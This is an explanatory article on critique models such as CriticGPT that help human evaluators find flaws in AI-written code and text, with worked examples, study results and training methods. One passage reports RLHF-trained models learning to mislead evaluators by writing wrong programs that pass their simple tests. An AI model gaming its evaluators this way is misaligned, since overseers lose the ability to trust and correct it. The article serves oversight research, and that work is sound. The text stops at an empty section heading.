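# Critique models as aids to human evaluators of code and text

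## What a critique model does and why evaluators might need one

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, which is one or more comments that each describe a flaw in the answer. A human evaluator reads the critique before reaching a verdict on the answer, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a label of "correct" or "incorrect". The critic is meant to help the evaluator miss fewer flaws, but the evaluator still decides the verdict.

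Companies that build language models depend on human verdicts at several points. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training step that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Contractors compare and rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. People also test models before release, and programmers check each other's code before it goes into a product (code review). Missed errors do harm in any of this work, but the harm compounds in RLHF because if evaluators regularly overlook some type of mistake, training does not discourage it and may even favour answers that hide it well. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the bugs in a codebase and the factual errors in a long essay as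 examples of what people fail to catch in full. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its remaining mistakes became subtler, and the comparisons that RLHF needs became harder to make.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. In a pilot, the students had checked each program with two or three simple test cases, and the trained model learned to write incorrect programs that passed such tests. The programming experiment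 partly built in this result, because it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human ratings. The reading result is harder to dismiss, because there the reward models had learned from human judgements. Both experiments used models with seven billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so they show that the effect can occur but are weak evidence of its size today.

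The volume of code to review is a separate problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company as it tried to double output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review came to cover more of them than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so the reduced scrutiny did no visible damage there, although these counts include only bugs that somebody noticed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI research projects, where human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines as traces of AI-written code increased.

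Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of helping people judge AI output that they could not judge reliably unaided. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz applies this to programming, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. One response is to give up on human verdicts. The software company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes as one side of an ongoing dispute. Critique models instead aim to help people reach better verdicts. A former colleague of OpenAI's alignment team, in a forum post also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, called AI help in noticing subtle problems a critical step in the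 most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems.

### The two main studies

Much of the direct evidence comes from two OpenAI papers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models on human-written criticisms of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. A model wrote some of the summaries, people doing an honest job wrote others, and people who deliberately hid a flaw wrote the rest. The evaluators were contractors OpenAI paid by the hour, all fluent in English and most native speakers. When assisted, they saw up to eight model-written comments on a summary before submitting their own list of flaws. The task required careful reading more than expertise, and Saunders, Yeh and colleagues concede that it is not hard for people.

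Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained with RLHF, largely on code in which contractors had planted bugs. The evaluators came from the contractor pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. McAleese and colleagues consider this group representative of the people who do such work for OpenAI, but acknowledge that better reviewers exist.

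Both critics are now old. In the post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that searches whole code repositories and runs code, and they write that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. But one of CriticGPT's samples still shows what a critic does about as clearly as any.

### A worked example: the "/safedir" function

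The task asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside a directory called "/safedir". McAleese and colleagues took it from an earlier study of whether programmers write less secure code when an AI assistant helps them. Stripped to its essentials, the model's solution works like this:

```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
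    raise FileAccessError
return open(full, "r")
```

The first line turns whatever the user typed into a full path and resolves any ".." (which means "go up one directory"). The second compares the beginning of that path, character by character, with the text "/safedir". Here is what happens to five inputs:

| Input | Full path | Starts with "/safedir"? | File really inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | /safedir/report.txt | yes | yes |
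| /etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir-old/report.txt | /safedir-old/report.txt | yes | no |
| /safedir/link, a symbolic link to /etc/passwd | /safedir/link | yes | no |

An evaluator in a hurry would probably try the first two inputs, and a more suspicious one would probably also try the third. The function handles all three correctly. It fails on the fourth because "/safedir-old" is a different directory whose name begins with the same characters. It fails on the fifth because a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) can sit inside the permitted directory while its target is elsewhere.

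CriticGPT attached a comment to the line with the comparison. The comment called the `startswith()` check insecure, warned that users could get around it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", and recommended Python's `os.path.commonpath` or a sturdier method. The evaluator can confirm the warning about similar directory names with one trial input. In Python, `"/safedir-old/report.txt".startswith("/safedir")` returns `True`, so the function would return a file that it should reject. Thinking of that attack unprompted takes some experience with file security, but an evaluator who knows basic Python can check it in a minute, even though they have to come up with the sample path themselves.

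The suggested fix also needs checking. `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so a correct check built on it would reject "/safedir-old". But it does not follow symbolic links, so a programmer who only swapped it in would leave the code still vulnerable to them.

The critique contained other comments too. One was that the function opens files only for reading, though nobody had asked for it to support writing. Another was that its error messages could expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of these issues. The evaluator therefore had to pick out the one serious flaw from lesser complaints written in much the same tone.

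Experienced programmers can make this mistake too, and competent reviewers can miss it. In 2025 the same flaw turned up in a public file server that other developers relied on, which Anthropic had published as a reference for connecting AI systems to local files. The security blog Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* explains that a user who gave the AI access to "/mnt/finance/data" also gave it access to the neighbouring "/mnt/finance/data-archived". OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) covers this matching-prefix problem, and its companion *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers symbolic links. These are the two problems that CriticGPT raised in its comment.

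### The argument for critics, and where it can break

Generalising from the example gives an argument with four premises:

1. The critic can find real flaws in an answer and state them.
2. Checking a stated flaw takes less skill than finding it.
3. Evaluators accept the true criticisms and reject the false ones.
4. Evaluators who know about more of the true flaws reach better verdicts.

If all four premises hold, people with critics judge AI output better than people without them. The "/safedir" comment is a favorable example for all four, but the conclusion may not hold if any one of them is false.

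Even recent models can fall short on premise 1. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-5.5, to identify the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task had gone wrong. The best exact-match rate was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and 26.8% on long software engineering tasks. Telling whether an attempt had failed was much easier, but a warning that doesn't locate the problem gives an evaluator nothing to check. Some flaws may also be hard to describe in a comment. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread over many lines of a program, and Saunders and colleagues say their approach offers no solution for problems that a model cannot put into words.

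In support of premise 2, Saunders and colleagues cite the everyday observation that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Their counterexample is a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions. A criticism of such a plan could be as hard to assess as the plan itself, and there is no quick check like running one line of Python.

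Premise 3 concerns people as much as models. Critique models sometimes report bugs that do not exist, and OpenAI admits that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading such a report. Saunders and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a misleading criticism of a good answer may look exactly like a sound criticism of a bad one. Evaluators who cannot tell the two apart by checking will judge by other features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in human–AI communication, evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Critiques are also written by a model, and there is no obvious reason why people would read them more critically than they read answers.

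McAleese and colleagues explicitly assume the fourth premise, which seems obvious, for most of their work. They also give a reason to doubt that assisted evaluators will lead to better-trained models, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that training would then pick up. Premise 4 can fail in a simpler way when the evaluator must choose between two answers. If the critic finds four small, genuine flaws in the better answer and misses the fatal one in the other, the evaluator knows more true things than before but is more likely to choose the worse answer.

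### Two hopes

Enthusiasts tend to want one of two things from critique models, and which one they want affects who should do the evaluating.

The more ambitious hope is that critics could replace scarce expertise, so that a person of ordinary skill with a good critic could judge work that now needs a specialist. OpenAI went further in 2022, saying that in the long run it wanted assistants that people could trust with "all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", which would leave people to communicate their preferences. If this works, people could oversee AI systems even when no available expert can assess the output alone, and the supply of experts would no longer limit oversight.

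The other hope is that critics make capable reviewers more thorough. An experienced programmer who knows why a prefix check is unsafe may still overlook one after reviewing dozens of pull requests that week. If a critic flags the line, the programmer can recognize the problem. OpenAI's 2024 description of how AI helps reviewers is closer to this view. It said that the AI "augments their skills", but that even an expert with a model's help may not be able to correctly evaluate an answer that is complex enough.

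The two hopes depend on the premises to different degrees. A critique model can replace expertise only if premises 2 and 3 hold for people who could not have found the flaw themselves and may struggle to recognise a false one, whereas an expert already has much of the ability needed to check a critique. Evidence for one hope is therefore weak evidence for the other. Testing them separately requires an experiment that gives critique models to experts and non-experts on the same task, but both OpenAI studies drew their evaluators from a single pool of contractors.

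## Answering, judging, stating a flaw and checking it: four different abilities

Both hopes require critics to produce criticisms that evaluators would not have thought of, and evaluators to be able to check them. These are separate abilities, and being good at the original task guarantees neither. Saunders and colleagues defined each one as a task with fixed inputs and a fixed output:

| Ability | Input | Output |
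|---|---|---|
| Answering | a question | an answer |
| Discriminating | a question and an answer | yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? |
| Critiquing | a question and an answer | a description of a flaw |
| Checking a critique | a question, an answer and a critique | yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? |

In one example, a story about a quiet king who never gives orders ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer to a question about the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom. A discriminator only has to output "yes, this has a flaw", while a critic has to write something like "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A person can check that critique in seconds by reading the end of the story, even if they missed the reference the first time. A discriminator can also be right for a bad reason, for instance because short answers in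 its training data usually had flaws. A critic can't rely on that shortcut because it has to state what the flaw is.

### How the 2022 critic was built

OpenAI trained the 2022 critic by supervised fine-tuning, which means that the model learned to imitate examples written by people. Contractors produced the examples in three rounds:

1. They wrote questions about passages and answered them, and OpenAI trained a first model on the answers.
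2. They read that model's answers and listed the flaws, keeping each criticism specific and limited to one problem. They graded each flaw on a four-step scale from minor to critical and rewrote the answers to fix the flaws.
3. They read 8 to 16 model-written critiques per answer and marked the helpful ones.

After each round, OpenAI trained a new model on everything collected so far. The final training set for summaries contained about 6,200 human answers, 31,300 labels for whether an answer had a flaw, 15,300 critiques, and 41,700 labels for whether a critique was helpful.

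An answer was labeled flawed if a contractor wrote at least one criticism of it, and perfect otherwise. The discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a contractor would find a flaw, which can differ from whether the answer had one.

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all the tasks so that the critic would not fail merely because it was weaker than the model it criticised. They expected joint training to give the critic access to any mistake that the answering model "knows about".

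For the two yes-or-no tasks they used the model's probabilities instead of its literal reply:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The critiqueability score applies this calculation to the question "does the answer contain a flaw?", and the helpfulness score applies it to "is this critique valid and helpful?". Both scores are needed because the critic's prompt already contains "yes" as the reply to the first question, so the critic writes a criticism even when the answer is perfect.

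In one randomly chosen sample from the appendix, the answer summarised Mike Pompeo's views on human rights and got a critiqueability score of 0.510. All five critiques concerned one spelling mistake, "principals" for "principles". The three that gave the right correction got helpfulness scores of 0.730, 0.704 and 0.584, while suggestions to add an "l" or an "a" got 0.127 and 0.151. A contractor's labels agreed with this split. But even the top-scoring critique was about spelling, and Saunders and colleagues suspect that their helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over severe flaws. The score was still useful when the model rewrote its answers, because critiques seemed to improve the result only if the model first picked the best of several by helpfulness score.

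### Measuring the gaps

An answer, a yes-or-no judgement and a written criticism have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues got around this by using each ability to select answers and then measuring how good the selected answers were. The model writes N answers to the same question (N was 2 in the main results), and there are three ways to proceed:

- G, for generating, is the quality of an average answer, with no selection.
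- D, for discriminating, is the quality of the answer that the discriminator rates least likely to contain a flaw.
- C, for critiquing, is the quality of the answer that comes off best when the model writes one critique of each answer and a human judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is.

D minus G measures how well the model can tell its good answers from its poor ones, and C minus G measures how much a human gains from its critiques. D minus C, which the paper calls the CD gap, compares the model's ability to recognise a bad answer with its ability to explain to a person what is wrong with it.

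Suppose one summary gets an important date wrong and the other leaves out a small detail. The discriminator gives them flaw scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so it selects the second. If the critique points out the wrong date, the human confirms a severe flaw and also selects the second. But if the critique is about a comma in the first summary, the human sees two minor criticisms and has little basis for choosing. In that case, the same model has helped as a discriminator but not as a critic.

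One of their quality measures was the win rate of the selected answer against an ordinary one. Without selection it is 50%, and with N answers to choose from it can reach at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers. In the two-answer case, the selected answer is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a tie, and a perfect selector wins the other half.

Larger models were better at critiquing their own summaries. Contractors rated more of their self-critiques as helpful, even though their answers were harder to fault. Contractors could find no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers, compared with more than 30% for the strongest. Human critiques were still clearly more helpful than the best model's. The trend was less consistent outside summarisation, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

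On summaries, the models' score for recognising flaws (D) was higher than their score for stating them (C), by about the same amount at every model size. Larger models were better at both.

Results differed on synthetic tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the critic must name a condition the answer violates. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for sets of reading-comprehension questions, so critiques were better than the discriminator for selecting answers on those tasks. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading comprehension.

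Saunders and colleagues lean towards reading the CD gap as the amount a model knows but does not say, though they name two effects that distort this measure. A human (or, in the synthetic tasks, a program) discards invalid critiques when C is measured, so the model can guess at flaws without being penalised for wrong guesses. This raises C and narrows the gap. The discriminator, meanwhile, might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's answers usually have flaws. That would raise D and widen the gap without the model knowing of a flaw, and no critique could usefully express such a guess. The quality ratings for summaries also came from people who miss flaws themselves.

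Showing the human eight critiques of each answer instead of one led to better selections, though apparently still not as good as the discriminator's. The model could evidently produce some of the missing criticisms if given more attempts.

### What later work did to the gap

McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, training discriminators to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

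That number should be close to zero if the ability to discriminate set an upper limit on the ability to critique. Discriminator scores also predicted critic performance poorly. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and they left the gap to future work.

The result is good evidence against treating the discriminator as an upper limit on the critic, but it doesn't show that critics now state every flaw they could. They still missed nearly half of these bugs, and there is no matching figure for cases where the critic failed and the discriminator was right. The comparison is also looser than in 2022, because the discriminators were separate models with a lot of extra training data, and a critic can make several comments, only one of which has to identify the bug.

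Saunders and colleagues mention that writing out a criticism may itself help the model work out whether the answer is wrong, which is a plausible reason why a critic could succeed where a discriminator fails. *DeepCritic* (2025) builds on this idea for mathematics. Its model critiques each step of a solution, then critiques its own critique, and only then labels the step correct or incorrect.

A model can judge an answer correctly but invent the reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out that a model rewarded only for predicting expert scores of flawed proofs can get full reward while describing problems that don't exist. It adds a second model, the meta-verifier, to check that the stated problems exist and justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise checks both the model's verdict on a proof and whether the errors it lists match those found by experts. Invented flaws matter more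 for human evaluators than for automatic scoring, because an evaluator who finds that the stated flaw doesn't exist may well conclude that the answer is fine, even though the model was right that something was wrong with it.

### Why checking a flaw should be easier than finding it

The theoretical case draws on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work grows with their size. Problems in the class P can be solved quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but finding one may not be quick. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

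Saunders and colleagues treat people as able to do only fast computations and models as having no limit, and ask what people could then train models to do. If people have to demonstrate solutions, they can only teach problems in P. If they rate solutions that a model found, they reach NP. Critiques take them one level further, to problems of this form:

there is an answer A such that no critique C of A passes the evaluator's check

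The evaluator only checks the critiques the model provides, and never has to search for an answer or a critique. A model that criticises critiques would add another level, and more levels could be added in the same way.

The 3-SAT task shows the saving on a small scale. One sample answer sets g to true and f and a to false, and the critique is that this violates the condition "not g, or f, or a". A reader can confirm this by looking up only three values. But the reader could also have checked every condition in a few minutes, so the critique saves work here but isn't necessary. Critiques are more interesting when nobody can check the whole answer.

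Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that confirming a 50-page proof is valid may be infeasible, while checking whether one step follows is often manageable. They define a witness as something that certifies an error, such as a failing test or a counterexample, and that a person can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A critique is a claim together with a witness. The verifier has a limited budget and rules the witness upheld, rejected or unresolved.

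This definition also shows what the complexity analogy assumes. Marro and colleagues require that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness, a standard real evaluators don't meet. If the critic finds no witness, their conclusion is only that the answer survived scrutiny. "No valid critique exists" is a much stronger claim than "this critic didn't find one". To address this, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) ran its model-based verifier five times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. The paper reports that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but did not measure how often.

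False criticisms are harder to deal with than true ones. An evaluator can usually confirm a true criticism by finding an example of the flaw, but a false one has no example to find, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop looking. If a critic writes that a function "may fail on unusual inputs", ten successful trials do not refute it. The obvious fix is to make the critic supply the evidence. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs the critic to quote the exact text it objects to, explain why that step fails and trace how the failure undermines the conclusion. Gaps that a competent grader could fill without a new idea don't count as flaws. However, an evaluator who insists on all this will also reject some true criticisms that the critic could not support in this detail.

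*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), however, states that verification is not always easier than generation, and that a verifier's effectiveness depends on the problem, the generator and the verifier. In the 2022 data, contractors comparing two critiques agreed about which was better roughly 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, we would expect more agreement. This is only indirect evidence, though, because ranking two critiques can be a matter of taste even when both are plainly true.

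### An experiment with critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find each further level of checking easier than the last. (A different team ran the 2024 study of models that learn to mislead people.) Wen and Lou's team recruited 32 graduates, 22 from science or engineering and 10 from the liberal arts. Most had worked full-time as data annotators. Each of the five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at every level.

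At the first level a participant answered the question and explained why. At the second, another participant read two such answers, wrote a critique of them and chose an option. At the third, someone read the two answers and two critiques of them, assessed the critiques and again chose an option. A "critique" in this study is therefore a comparison that ends in a fresh answer, where an OpenAI critic would list the flaws in one answer. The arrows in the table run from answering to critiquing to critiquing the critiques:

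| Task | Accuracy (%) | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College English | 49.1 → 58.1 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 17.0 → 15.8 | 3.07 → 3.25 → 3.52 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 → 82.5 → 90.6 | 14.6 → 14.6 → 15.5 | 3.20 → 3.86 → 3.98 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 → 78.7 → 84.4 | 17.8 → 13.9 → 10.3 | 3.82 → 4.03 → 4.08 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 → 75.0 → 79.7 | 16.7 → 16.0 → 15.0 | 3.89 → 4.21 → 4.31 |
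| Civil service exam | 69.7 → 84.4 → 85.9 | 16.3 → 15.5 → 12.6 | 3.83 → 4.03 → 4.03 |

Accuracy rose at every step, confidence never fell, and people mostly got faster even though they had more to read. On two tasks, the study added a level of critiques of critiques of critiques. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, at about 14 minutes per question.

The later participants had other people's work in front of them, so some improvement is unsurprising. A critique of critiques uses the work of five people, who could instead simply vote. When Wen and colleagues compared the two methods at roughly equal total effort, most of the advantage disappeared. In mathematics the critique of critiques still did better, at 90.6% against 86.6% for a vote among critiques. In Chinese reading the two tied. On the other three tasks the lead over the best vote was at most 1.6 percentage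 points, or one question out of 64. The next level of critique did somewhat better, leading the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, but that is still only two or three questions. So people found it easier to judge when they could see other people's judgements, but outside mathematics there is little sign that layered critiques work better than voting.

The same participants then reviewed the output of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions where the models did better than they did. This table gives percentages of correct answers:

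| Task and model | AI answering | People answering | People critiquing AI answers | People critiquing AI critiques | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People score much higher when they critique a model's answers than when they answer the questions themselves, but much of that gain comes from reading the work of a model that is better at the task. A participant who copied the larger model's English answers would have scored 65.6%. People who critiqued those answers scored 67.2%, which is one more question right. In mathematics, they scored 5 to 7 points higher than the models.

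Accuracy did not rise steadily here as it did in the first experiment. In three of the four rows it dropped at the last level, and in the fourth it dropped one level earlier and then recovered. In two of the twelve comparisons, people did worse than the AI output they were reviewing. Confidence was not a reliable sign of these problems. With the smaller model's English answers, it was highest at the last level, where accuracy had fallen by three points.

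The study doesn't establish why AI output was harder to build on. The questions were more difficult, which may explain part of it. Two answers from one model probably also share more mistakes than two answers from different people, so comparing the model's answers is less informative. Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about the worst case, in which everything the evaluator reads is mistaken. Their tests with AI critics suggest that evaluators would do badly in this case. When both answers were wrong, a critic based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 found the right option 1.1% of the time, and one based on Google's Gemma 2 9B found it 13.6% of the time. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger critics may well do better.

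### A hard case: two comments on an encryption program

The "/safedir" comment was easy to check because one trial input settled it. Another sample in the appendix of McAleese and colleagues is much less convenient. The task asks for one Python function that encrypts a string with a secret key and one that decrypts it. A human programmer wrote the solution. With the variables renamed, it works like this:

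```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(text, key):
    aes = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    scrambled, _ = aes.encrypt_and_digest(text)
    return scrambled, aes.nonce

def decrypt(pair, key):
    scrambled, nonce = pair
    aes = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX, nonce=nonce)
    return aes.decrypt(scrambled)
```

CriticGPT made two substantive comments. According to the first, which is about the import line, `Cryptodome` is the preferred name for the pycryptodome library, and importing it as `Crypto` risks a clash with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library. According to the second, the program discards the "digest", or authentication tag, and so cannot tell whether anyone has altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, meaning that the flaw it reports does not exist, but they don't say which.

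Both comments sound as if they were written by someone who knows the library. The second one is correct. In the mode that this program uses, encryption produces the scrambled message and a tag, a short code calculated from the message and the key. The recipient recalculates the tag, and a mismatch reveals tampering. The underscore in `scrambled, _` discards the tag, and `decrypt` never checks one. An evaluator who knows this can produce a witness by encrypting the bytes `b"pay 100"`, flipping one particular bit of the result and decrypting it. The output is `b"pay 900"`, with no error. The behaviour is real, though one can argue about how much it matters, since the task asked only for encryption and decryption.

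The first comment mixes true and false statements. Pycrypto is outdated, and it uses the name `Crypto`, so installing it alongside pycryptodome causes trouble. But `Cryptodome` is not pycryptodome's preferred name. Its developers publish pycryptodome, which installs under `Crypto` so that it can replace the old library, and a separate package, pycryptodomex, which installs under `Cryptodome`. The import line is the normal way to use pycryptodome. If the programmer followed the advice and changed only that line, the program would stop working on a machine that has only pycryptodome installed. This comment is therefore the more likely hallucination, though someone concerned about the name clash could defend half of it.

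To check the critic's comment about the import, an evaluator has to know how the developers package the library or think of looking it up, and general skill in Python is not enough. Running the program does not settle the matter, because the critic only spoke of a risk, and the import could work as written and still be risky. Importing `Cryptodome` instead produces an error, but an evaluator who trusts the critic would probably assume they had forgotten to install something. To check the second comment, the evaluator needs to know what an authentication tag does. McAleese and colleagues observed that their contractors sometimes lacked this sort of knowledge, and they mention particular Python libraries as an example.

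The critique also misses a more basic flaw. The task says "a given string", but in current versions of Python `encrypt` fails with an error when it gets an ordinary string, because the library accepts only bytes. An evaluator with no knowledge of cryptography could find this error by trying the function on the word "hello".

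## Training a critic on planted bugs

An evaluator who cannot tell whether a comment about a Python library is true cannot rate that comment reliably. This is a problem for training as well as for use, because RLHF trains a critic on people's ratings of its critiques, and the critic can get good ratings for confident claims that nobody checked. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by having contractors plant bugs in the code. A rater who already knows about a serious bug can at least tell whether a critique mentions it.

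### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI started from questions and ChatGPT answers in its own RLHF data. It picked answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Most of the training examples then went through these steps:

1. A contractor edits the code to introduce subtle bugs and describes each bug as if they had caught it in code review.
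2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses each bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
5. The critic practises writing critiques, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring critiques more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the critic.

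As an illustration of the first step, suppose ChatGPT had written a correct version of the "/safedir" function:

```python
full = os.path.realpath(path)
if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full, "r")
```

Here `realpath` follows symbolic links. A contractor could replace it with `abspath`, which does not, and describe the symbolic-link flaw this reintroduces. The altered function still handles every ordinary path correctly, so a reviewer who tries only a few inputs would probably miss the bug.

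The check in the second step mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches, because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it catches the bug half the time, the chance is 88%. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the check, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the researchers. They updated the critic used for the check twice, so contractors designed much of the data to get past ChatGPT and much of it to get past an early CriticGPT.

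The rating form had several questions because a critique can describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, or be accurate but trivial. Contractors used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate whether a critique included the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a true but unimportant complaint) or a fake problem, and how concise it was. They also rated its overall quality, which the reward model learned to predict. They tended to overrate the critique made from their own descriptions, but occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive.

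OpenAI otherwise kept the method close to ChatGPT's training, to see how much the special data contributed. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT and received less fine-tuning compute. Unless noted otherwise, "CriticGPT" in the results below also includes a search procedure that samples many critiques, picks one using the reward model, and controls its length.

### Why a known target helps

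McAleese and colleagues give several reasons why OpenAI planted bugs instead of asking contractors to rate critiques of unaltered answers. Many unaltered answers contain no severe flaw, so critiques of them teach the critic little. When an answer does have one, the rater may not notice that a critique missed it, and may be unable to check an obscure claim. Ratings would then depend more on the critique's style.

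Data on agreement between raters support this. When two contractors rated the same critiques, they agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Agreement on which of two critiques was better was low for poorly rated code from real use, but significantly higher for code with a planted bug and a written description of it.

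Raters can agree and still be inaccurate, though. Two raters who have read the same description will probably both favour the critique that mentions the planted bug, even if another critique found a real bug that the contractor didn't know was there. But a reward model can't learn much from ratings that vary with the rater, so some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and natural ones, which are errors that the answering model made by itself. This suggests that critics learn something useful from planted bugs beyond how to find other planted bugs. However, the scores came from GPT-4, and the paper reports no human evaluation of these critics.

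OpenAI's researchers suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Code without planted bugs has fewer serious flaws to learn from. The critics trained without planted bugs may also have had less data, since most of OpenAI's training data came from planting.

### What planted bugs leave out

The natural bugs in the study came from programming answers that a contractor had rated low, citing a clear problem. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. When contractors reviewed code with natural bugs rather than planted ones, other contractors more often judged their critiques comprehensive, meaning the critiques omitted no clear and severe flaw.

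Training on planted bugs therefore had a drawback. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search procedure did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. One possible explanation is that a person asked to plant a subtle bug might change a boundary condition, but would be less likely to rewrite the program so that it answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. If models often make the second kind of mistake, a critic trained on the first kind gets little practice at reporting it.

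On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT having had less training and partly to its caution, since it made fewer claims and a larger share of them were true. For a fairer comparison, they trained a version of ChatGPT about as much as CriticGPT. CriticGPT beat this version on natural bugs in both precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that are reported). So its training carried over to natural bugs, though less well than its results on planted bugs would suggest.

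Neither set represents natural bugs that nobody noticed, which evaluators most need help with. Contractors knew about the planted bugs because they had made them, and about the natural ones because someone had already found them. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to replace people in planting the bugs, since the models' bugs would probably look more like the mistakes models make. But their variety would still be limited to what the planting model came up with.

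### The critic alone against human contractors

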